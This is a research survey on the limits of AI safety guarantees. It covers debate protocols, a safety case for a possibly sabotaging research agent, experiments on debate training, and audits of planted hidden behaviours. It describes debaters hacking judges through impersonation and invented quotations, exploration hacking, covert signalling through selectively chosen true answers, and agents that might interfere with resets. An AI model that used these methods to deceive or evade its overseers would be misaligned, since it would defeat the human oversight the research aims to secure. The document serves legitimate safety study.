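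A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of the structure of human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give an example in *How to Avoid Debate*, in which a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier. They object that debate needs two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful. One of their methods instead assumes that the judgments follow a low-degree polynomial, a rigid pattern in which a few values determine many others. A standard construction can put a database into this form, but there is little reason to expect human opinions to fit it.

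Their other method assumes that the conclusion stays the same if a small share of the judgments is wrong, so the verifier can check a random sample. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of low sensitivity. In the example with 66 supporting studies, a report drawn at random from all 99 would be one of the 17 false ones about one time in six, compared with one in four when Bob samples only from the 66. The method therefore still needs a regularity assumption about the argument, even without a second debater.

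### What it means for honesty to win

The result for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then replies. For every strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a reply that limits her reward, but he may need different replies for different strategies. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors every move has a reply that beats it, but no reply beats every move. A Bob who has learned to answer one version of Alice could therefore fail against the next.

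This guarantee is also an average over a fixed distribution of questions. Like the margins in conformal prediction, it can mislead if a rare kind of question becomes common in use.

In the October 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, one that a player can follow without knowing what the opponent will do. The guarantee holds for each question separately, so a wrong answer is as likely to be caught on a rare question as on a common one with the same ρ and d. This is an improvement, but "dominant" needs qualification. A Bob who knew where the flaw was could win more often than one who followed the random procedure. And in a single debate with ρ = 4 and d = 5, lying may raise Alice's chance of losing by as little as 1 in 1,024. Honesty has a large advantage only over many debates. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training, which is a separate question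 from whether they exist.

### Visible failures and a hidden one

Most of the assumptions behind safety guarantees can fail without anyone noticing, but stability is an exception. Neither recursive protocol needs stability to stop a dishonest Alice. If an honest Alice has only a sensitive argument for a true claim, she loses or earns little, and users see that debate has failed to support the answer. In prover-estimator debate, users can detect this failure when Alice's average reward is below the level an honest Alice could guarantee herself. This check works only if Bob is about as good as the theorem requires, since a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn more.

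This assumption makes debate less useful. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 if Alice presents them all at once. Splitting the proof in two at each level reduces the sensitivity of each step to 2, but it takes ten levels, and the sensitivities multiply to 2^10, which is still about 1,000. Requiring provability limits debate in a similar way, because an AI system that knows the right answer but cannot answer the sub-questions will also lose.

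If developers find that debate rejects too many good answers, they will want to make arguments more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Suppose there are 101 pieces, each right two-thirds of the time. The majority is wrong less than once in 3,000 times if the pieces are independent, but a third of the time if they all repeat one source.

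The protocol does not check this independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that asking for more judgments cannot verify it. Verifying it requires understanding where the evidence comes from. Safety therefore depends on the independence used to create stability, though not on stability itself. If the independence assumption is false, the wrong answer wins undetected because the argument still passes every stability check.

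### Premises that no protocol removes

Every protocol treats the judge's answers at the bottom of the argument as correct, at least on average. The 2023 protocol allows for judgments that vary at random, but a mistake that every rater makes becomes part of the theorem's definition of truth. The recursive protocols also assume that correct sub-answers lead to a correct conclusion under the agreed rule. This assumption can fail if journals publish mainly positive results, because Alice can report every study accurately and the majority can still be wrong.

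The theorems also assume that an argument of the right form exists for the answers people want. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that research in this area generally assumes the true answers belong to a class of problems that a debate procedure can certify, and argues that learning should be central instead. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that assuming very accurate predictions may give AI systems too much credit. Like all results about equilibria, these theorems apply only if training produces the strategies they describe.

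Even a correct verdict may not be enough for safety. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among many true arguments, and can use that freedom to pursue another goal. For example, an AI system asked whether a bridge is safe might answer correctly but cite only facts that make one supplier look good.

Holland and colleagues analyse a case in which Alice uses the 2023 protocol to reveal a hidden fact. The judge accepts slightly inaccurate probabilities, so Alice can shade each one up or down without losing. Each round carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking several rounds together for persistent deviations, which makes this strategy harder but gives the judge more work. This check does not prevent Alice from choosing which true things to say.

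## Debate in training, with learned debaters and fallible judges

The theorems about debate describe ideal players and treat the judge's answers as correct. To argue from them that a real system is safe, a developer also has to show that training produces such players and that real judges are good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that argument would need.

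### A safety case with four claims

The sketch, by a team at AISI, concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent is slightly more capable than people, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours in place of one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. It trains the agent through debate before use and continues the training during use. To show that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

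1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps that fraction below a limit ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

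Claim 1 assumes that the debaters tried enough strategies in training. Claim 2 relies on a debate theorem that requires a stability condition, and on human judgments reliable enough to settle the final questions. Claims 3 and 4 assume low-stakes use, in which continued training can correct errors before they add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

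Claim 2 could also fail because prover-estimator debate, unlike protocols with cross-examination, does not penalise a debater for using one word in two senses in different sub-claims. A judge who sees only one of those sub-claims would not notice the inconsistency. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters in earlier OpenAI studies with human participants could win by using ambiguous language.

### Reaching an equilibrium

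The equilibrium theorems do not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which tends to raise its reward against its current opponent. Two learners may cycle through strategies without converging, or settle where no small change helps although a large one would. For example, suppose Bob can expose a certain kind of false argument only by finding the faulty step and explaining it in terms the judge understands. If neither skill brings a reward without the other, getting slightly better at one brings none, and Bob may never acquire both.

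Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three parts. A proof could show that suitable debaters exist and need only a feasible amount of computation. Flat reward curves suggest that training has settled. The third part, that training has settled near a global equilibrium, has the least support. Efficient methods exist for finding equilibria in games whose strategies fit in a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game.

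Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. Suppose a debater wins 60% of its debates but has another line of argument that would win 90%. If it would use that line once in a million debates and training lasts for 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it never tries the line. Its win rate then levels off at 60%, as it would if 60% were the best possible result. A model might also avoid certain answers so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. In either case claim 1 fails, but the training record looks the same as a successful one.

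One partial test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, the pair was not in equilibrium. If it holds steady, that is some evidence for claim 1, but Bob may have left the same arguments untried, especially if one network plays both parts. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees about exploration, and call this a major gap.

### Low stakes and continued training

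Let D be the most damage that one wrong decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before its next round of training. Buhl and colleagues use Paul Christiano's definition, in which a setting is low-stakes if D · k is small compared with the total value at stake. If D is £1,000 and k is 500, a system that suddenly goes wrong can do at most £500,000 of damage before it is retrained.

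With a perfect reward signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows at most in proportion to D · k · √T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this limit only tenfold. But if the equilibrium includes a fraction ε′ of wrong answers, training does not correct them, because they win their debates. They add a term proportional to D · ε′ · T, which grows at a constant rate with each decision. With ε′ at 0.1% and a million decisions, this term comes to £1 million.

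If a single decision can cause a catastrophe, continued training comes too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues accept that claims 3 and 4 both fail in such settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They hope that an early system could be in a low-stakes setting if it is used carefully for safety research.

### Errors at random and errors in chosen places

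Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions to produce a paper, 0.1% of them (ten) are wrong, and sabotage requires five particular actions to go wrong together. If errors occur independently and at random, the chance of this is 0.001^5, or one in 10^15. Even if any of a million different sets of five would suffice, the chance is at most one in a billion. An agent that chooses where to make its ten errors can place five of them where they matter, with the same error rate.

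Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst case and count errors instead of multiplying probabilities. If sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, the company must show that the agent cannot get away with Z of them in one run. If Z is 5 and a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate must be below 0.05%.

That limit has to hold within each run, because a low average doesn't rule out clusters of errors. An agent that makes no errors in 99 papers and 1,000 in the hundredth also has an average rate of 0.1%. Errors must not add up across runs either, so the company resets the data centre. This could still fail if the agent interferes with the reset, or if separate copies coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

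Judges' errors raise the same problem. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 20% of debates, an honest answer still wins 80% of the time, so training still favours honesty. But a judge who is always wrong about one kind of question and right about the rest can also be 80% accurate, and training with that judge teaches the system to answer every question of that kind wrongly. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out and worry only about systematic ones. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an AISI post, Anthropic's research agenda identifies the same weakness. One suggestion is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, though this works only for biases the debaters recognise and have a reason to report.

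### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic protects a judge during training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) They trained a model in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the ordinary version, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who read the solution and wrote a short critique. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

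Without a critic, Alice's reward rose while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that untrained model judges for maths are easy to exploit. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

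The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the right answers are unknown. The steadiness supports claim 3 as well as claim 2, since continued training against a judge that becomes easier to fool would raise the error rate instead of limiting it. Part of the delay may be due to the debate runs using a quarter of the learning rate and training Alice on only half of each batch, which could postpone the problem even without a critic. However, debates against a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic, so Bob's training seems to matter.

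The benefit also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they stop a critic from explaining a subtle error fully. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic who wins nearly every debate is easy to notice, but a subtler exploit might show up only in a comparison with the right answers.

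They also found evidence against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained him on the true answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. With a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge accepted them. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

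Two results bear on claim 1. The researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training and found no consistent improvement by either after about 40% of the run, and no clear cycles. This is good evidence that training had settled, but every opponent came from the same run, so the test could not detect a strategy that neither player had tried. They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training restored her accuracy to about its usual peak. She must still have given some right answers for training to reinforce, so the result is weak evidence about how training would affect a model that never gives them.

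### What a critic adds to a judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges without training the debaters. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The solver argued for its solution either alone or alongside a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the models and the prompt. For the other two pairs, there was no clear effect.

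Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right solutions about as often as before. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer right solutions, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

Where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Both problems occurred in both pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, but developers can measure both before they trust a judge. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is a little discouraging for protocols that depend on many rounds, although these rebuttals did not split a claim into smaller ones.

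*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The five human experiments had 507 participants. In the main one, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which was sometimes false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

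This is encouraging for claim 2, but less so than the 16-point rise suggests. With about 100 people per experiment, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points, so that figure is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. The debate group also started well below the adviser group, and some of its gain may be due to an unluckily low start.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. These findings seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose model judge benefited from a critic. One possible reason is that a judge can check a step of mathematics but not an unfamiliar fact. Also, one debater in the study by Carro and colleagues always had to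 defend a false statement.

Rhetoric can move human judges even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. A model then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to overweight what they hear first. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

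A shift of that size matters most where judges are nearly undecided. If an honest debater would win 55% of debates on some kind of question, and only the opponent used these techniques, the honest debater would win about 46% and training would reward the false answer.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the opposing speeches stayed the same and nobody pointed out the fallacies or the empty jargon. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges and none in the opposite direction. But training selects arguments in much the same way, and can do so from far more candidates.

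### Judging questions without known answers

Claim 2 needs a limit on systematic error, which higher average accuracy does not guarantee. Judges could improve from 41% to 58% overall and still be wrong every time about one kind of question. The unfavourable findings therefore matter more here, because Bob's long critiques and the rewritten detective arguments both exploited errors in a predictable direction.

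All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on those. Debate, however, is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody knows. To carry the results over, a developer has to assume that judges make similar errors on both kinds of question. This is an assumption about distribution shift, and it can't be confirmed without the missing answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a coding agent. Tests can show that its code runs correctly, but not that the code is easy to maintain, which people also want. For such questions, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases, but they acknowledge that unknown biases could remain.

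The experiments also used simpler games than the recent theorems describe. UK AISI made this point about two well-known studies from 2024, and the 2026 experiments likewise had debaters argue about a whole answer instead of splitting it into sub-claims. The experiments did not test stability or obfuscated arguments.

### Juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that juries of diverse judges might reduce the risk. According to Carro and colleagues, the argument has two main conditions. The judges must not share the same biases, because a majority vote preserves a shared error however large the jury is. The jury must also be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, not only on average.

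A calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose seven judges err independently. If each has a 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. But if a debater finds a claim on which each judge has a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong 71% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Shared errors also make a panel of judges less useful. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, a formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that K judges are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about this level of correlation among nine language models. In the *SLMJury* experiments, the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.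 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that asking one judge repeatedly also adds little when its errors are correlated. The eight votes in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues could therefore reduce random noise but not the judge's bias toward long critiques.

Human juries did better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No form of voting significantly improved the accuracy of model panels. Discussion among seven varied model judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but accuracy fell slightly among seven copies of one model, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

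*RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted judge on a panel can distort an ordinary average without limit, and offers a voting rule that tolerates corruption in up to half the judges. This guarantee does not cover a bias that most of the judges share.

### Correct answers with another aim

The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, which does not rule out the hidden aims that Holland and colleagues describe. One of their examples is a search for any marked entry in a long list. If both halves of the list contain marked entries, the searcher can return one from the first half to signal "yes" or one from the second half to signal "no". Either answer is correct, so a judge who checks only correctness finds nothing wrong.

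Alice leaks a hidden fact much more slowly in the 2023 debate protocol, where she reveals it by shading her probabilities. For an argument with K = 1, she can safely shade each probability by only about 0.04 percentage points. Leaving constants aside, she would need nearly six million rounds to convey one yes-or-no fact, because the information also depends on the square of the shading. Checking 10,000 rounds together would reduce the safe shading to about 0.007 points and raise the number of rounds to about 225 million, but the judge would then have to examine 10,000 steps instead of one.

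These results come from a formal model, without experiments on trained debaters, and the slow leak matters only in very long debates. Selectively reporting true things is a more practical way to mislead, and it bears on claim 4. Buhl and colleagues list subtly misleading but true statements as a possible form of sabotage that debate might not catch. They would reduce the risk by debating the agent's individual actions as well as its finished paper, and by resetting the data centre to make it harder to coordinate a bias across many papers.

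## Evidence that can partly test an assumption

Data can sometimes support a theorem's conclusion without confirming its assumption. An assumption can be false without undermining the conclusion, so a useful test only has to rule out the violations that would undermine it.

### Testable learning

*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) applies this idea to learning from data in which some labels are wrong. Many fast algorithms for this problem find a rule whose error rate is within ε of that of the best rule of some type. The proofs for these algorithms assume that the inputs follow a known distribution, such as the normal distribution. No finite sample can confirm this, because a distribution spread over a vast number of separate points can produce samples that look the same.

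Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore pair the learner with a test that accepts or rejects the data. The pair must meet two conditions:

- **Composability.** Whatever distribution the data come from, if the test accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner very probably finds a rule within ε of the best.
- **Completeness.** If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the test accepts with probability at least 3/4.

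Repeating the test can bring these two probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as the user likes. Composability requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The test may accept inputs that are not normally distributed, but only if the learner still works on them.

Their main example is learning a halfspace, a rule that says yes when a weighted total of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The algorithm works as follows:

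1. Reject the data if more than a tiny share of the inputs have extremely large values, and drop the inputs that do.
2. Calculate the average of every product of input variables up to a fixed degree, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴. For the standard normal distribution these three averages are 1, 0 and 3. Reject if any average is noticeably off.
3. Otherwise accept, fit a low-degree polynomial to the labels, and turn it into a yes-or-no rule.

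The proof shows that if the averages match, any weighted total of the inputs will rarely be extreme and will rarely fall in any one narrow interval. A low-degree polynomial can then approximate every halfspace closely, so the fitted rule is nearly as good as the best halfspace. The test can succeed where a test of normality cannot because it checks only these few properties. It still takes a lot of computation, since with 100 variables there are about 4.6 million averages up to degree 4, and high accuracy requires a much higher degree. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) later matched the guarantees of learners whose running time grows only polynomially.

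Measuring the rule's error on fresh data cannot replace the test. If the rule gets 25% of fresh cases wrong, the labels may be so noisy that no halfspace does better, or the learner may have missed a nearly perfect halfspace because the assumption was false. For safety, though, the error rate usually matters more than whether a better rule exists, and fresh labelled cases measure it directly. A test is more useful when no labelled cases from actual use are available.

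*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) addresses learning when the inputs in use may differ from the training inputs by any amount. The learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from use. It must either reject or give a rule with an error rate of at most ε in use, and it must accept if the inputs have the same distribution in both settings.

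One of their methods checks for inputs on which plausible rules disagree. Suppose a tank is safe up to some unknown pressure and unsafe above it. In the training data, every tank at 4.9 bar or below was safe and every tank at 5.1 bar or above was unsafe. A learner that sets the limit at 5.0 bar can be wrong only in the gap between 4.9 and 5.1. If none of 3,000 tanks in use falls in that gap, the error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule, even if most of the tanks have pressures that were rare in training. If many tanks fall in the gap, the learner rejects.

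The method still assumes that the same rule is right in both settings. If the tanks in use are corroded and burst at 3 bar, the test accepts and the system classifies them as safe. When no single rule is right in both settings, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the term in the domain adaptation bound that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

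Testing can also take far more computation than learning. In a monotone rule, raising an input never changes a yes to a no. With n yes-or-no inputs, learning such rules takes about 2^√n steps, ignoring constants, but any valid pair of test and learner takes about 2^n. For n = 100, that is about 1,000 steps against 10^30. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If every label is a coin flip, learning is trivial because all rules are equally good, but no polynomial-time test can check this assumption.

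Completeness is also a weak requirement. It only requires the test to accept when the distribution matches the assumption exactly, so a valid test might reject almost every real data set. Researchers have therefore developed "tolerant" tests, which must also accept distributions close to the assumed one, and *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) extends them to more types of rule. The efficient tests so far cover rules such as halfspaces and small decision trees, which are much simpler than a language model.

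### Replacing an assumption with a range

If no test is available, an analyst can work out what follows from weaker versions of the assumption. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, for problems where even unlimited data would leave several answers possible.

Suppose auditors can judge 95% of a system's outputs and find that 1% of those are harmful. The other 5% are too technical to judge. The overall rate of harmful outputs is 0.95% if all the unjudged outputs are harmless and 5.95% if they are all harmful. More audits of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of missing outcomes, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains.

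The usual shortcut is to assume that the missing cases resemble the others, which gives exactly 1%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes bounded-variation assumptions, which fall between these extremes and limit the difference between the observed and unobserved averages. If the technical outputs are harmful at least as often as the others, but by no more than 10 percentage points, the overall rate is between 1% and 1.5%. Nobody can check the 10-point limit against these data, but people can debate it and recalculate the range with a different limit, such as 20 points.

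Manski calls the trade-off the principle of decreasing credibility. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes it: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." But weaker assumptions can give a range too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very conservative.

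The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a similar method for comparisons without random assignment. Suppose a company compares pairs of tasks that look alike on paper, one monitored and one not. In 100 of the pairs, exactly one of the two tasks led to an accident, and in 80 of those it was the unmonitored one. If the company had chosen which task to monitor by coin flip, this would be very strong evidence that monitoring helps. But staff may have skipped monitoring on tasks they knew to be riskier. Rosenbaum's method assumes that such hidden differences change the odds of going unmonitored by at most a factor Γ (gamma). If monitoring had no effect, the probability that the accident came from the unmonitored task would then be at most Γ/(1 + Γ). For Γ = 2 that is two-thirds, and 80 out of 100 would still be very unlikely. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches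 about 2.6, so the company has to judge whether hidden differences could have changed the odds that much.

### Breakdown points

The value of 2.6 is a breakdown point, the smallest violation of an assumption at which the conclusion no longer follows. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, credit the idea in this form to Joel Horowitz and Manski. Breakdown analysis reverses the usual order by fixing the conclusion and looking for the weakest assumption that supports it.

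For example, if the measured risk is 0.1% and people will tolerate 1%, the total variation bound allows a distance of at most 0.9% between testing and use. Data can give a lower limit on that distance. A classifier that tells test cases from real ones 50.5% of the time, on an equal mix, shows that the distance is at least 1%, which is already too large. The language models' ability to recognise public test transcripts implies a distance of at least 53%, about sixty times the allowed maximum. The true risk could still be below 1%, but this bound would no longer show it.

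*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) defines the falsification point as the smallest amount by which an assumption must be relaxed before the data no longer refute it. If this is above the breakdown point, the largest relaxation under which the conclusion still holds, the argument has failed. If it is below, someone has to judge whether the true violation is small enough for the conclusion to hold, because the data cannot determine this.

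When two assumptions are doubtful, the breakdown point becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. In the same example, the graders may also have missed some failures in testing. If they missed half, the true risk in testing was 0.2%, which leaves less room for a shift.

| Share of failures missed by graders | Largest distance that keeps the risk within 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
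| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0 |

Checking each assumption alone would miss this interaction. Masten and Poirier applied the method to a study of how serving as a child soldier in Uganda affected later wages. Weak conclusions still held when both assumptions failed at once, but some stronger ones depended heavily on the assumption that who served was effectively random.

When no formula links the violation to the risk, a simulation can be used to estimate how one affects the other. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examined a classifier that predicts whether someone gets treatment, relying heavily on how much a condition interferes with their work. The simulation gradually weakened the link between work interference and treatment while leaving the distribution of inputs unchanged. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell below its safety threshold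 when the link had weakened by about 0.35 on the simulation's scale. A monitor that checked only the inputs would not have detected the problem. The reliability of the 0.35 estimate depends on how accurately the simulation models the causes.

### Planted violations

A safety audit relies on the assumption that auditors would probably find a hidden harmful tendency if the model had one. Researchers can test this by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether auditors find the misbehavior. Natural cases are less suitable because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, researchers often do not know the truth about them. The deliberately trained models are called model organisms, after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

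In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. To instil the behaviour, they trained each model on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

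Audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on average on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The investigator also knew there was something to find.

These rates show that a clean audit can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden harmful behaviour. If the audit catches 22.2% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. An audit that caught 90% would lower it to about 1%.

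Missing a planted behaviour is good evidence that a check is weak. Detecting one is much weaker evidence that the check works on natural misbehaviour, because training on a narrow topic can leave marks that natural misbehaviour might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 narrowly trained models with that of the original models as they read ordinary web text. For a model trained to love cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", although the text had nothing to do with cats. An AI investigator with this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than investigators who could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the marks, but the researchers could not be sure that no other problems remained.

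In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) put the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models in seven different ways, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The success of tools for reading the models' internal activity still varied greatly with the training method. The tools often did worse when the quirk came from the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They generally did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model.

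However, planted cases are not always too easy. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and that this damage can hide the behaviour from some tools. Among 19 of the quirky models, one simple tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted model still has the knowledge, conversation and reasoning style of the original. Passing this check rules out some known differences from natural cases, but nobody can compare planted models with natural violations that have not been found.

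### Making a violation cost usefulness

Engineers can sometimes change a system so that a false assumption makes it less useful instead of dangerous. The tank system could decline to judge any tank between 4.9 and 5.1 bar. If 30% of tanks moved into that range, the system would give 30% fewer answers but no more wrong ones. Runtime monitors that hand control to a backup work similarly, as does the rule in debate that rejects arguments that aren't stable enough.

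Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that can decline to answer individual cases. The learner must decline at most a fraction ε of cases like those in training, and must answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the cases it meets in use. They prove that, without assumptions about the training data, meeting both limits is computationally as hard as accepting or rejecting a whole data set, and probably infeasible even for halfspaces. A learner of halfspaces avoids this difficulty if it can request labels for inputs it chooses.

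The redesigned system also relies on assumptions. Declining protects against unfamiliar inputs but not against familiar inputs whose right answers have changed, as with the corroded tanks. Declining must also be safe, which it is for a chatbot but often not for a car in traffic. It can also make a system much less useful. After exact reweighting, the classifier in *Available Guardrails* answered fewer than half of requests, and people who depend on a system like that will be tempted to loosen its settings.

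### How doubt limits the whole claim

These methods reduce doubt about an assumption without removing it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how the remaining doubt affects the final figure. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A formal guarantee limits only P(X | A), the probability of failure given its assumptions. Suppose it puts that probability at one in a million, people are 95% confident in the assumptions, and the failure rate would be 10% if the assumptions were false. The overall probability of failure is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the figure in the theorem. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would barely change this total. With the original limit, the probability that the assumptions are false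 would have to fall from 5% to about one in 100,000 before the two terms were equal.

The 95% and 10% are guesses that would be hard to improve, but the conclusion does not need precise figures. If the chance that the assumptions are false and the failure rate in that case were both only 1%, the total failure rate would still be a hundred times the theorem's figure. Doubt about the assumptions could in principle lower an estimate, but nearly any correction to a tiny estimate raises it.

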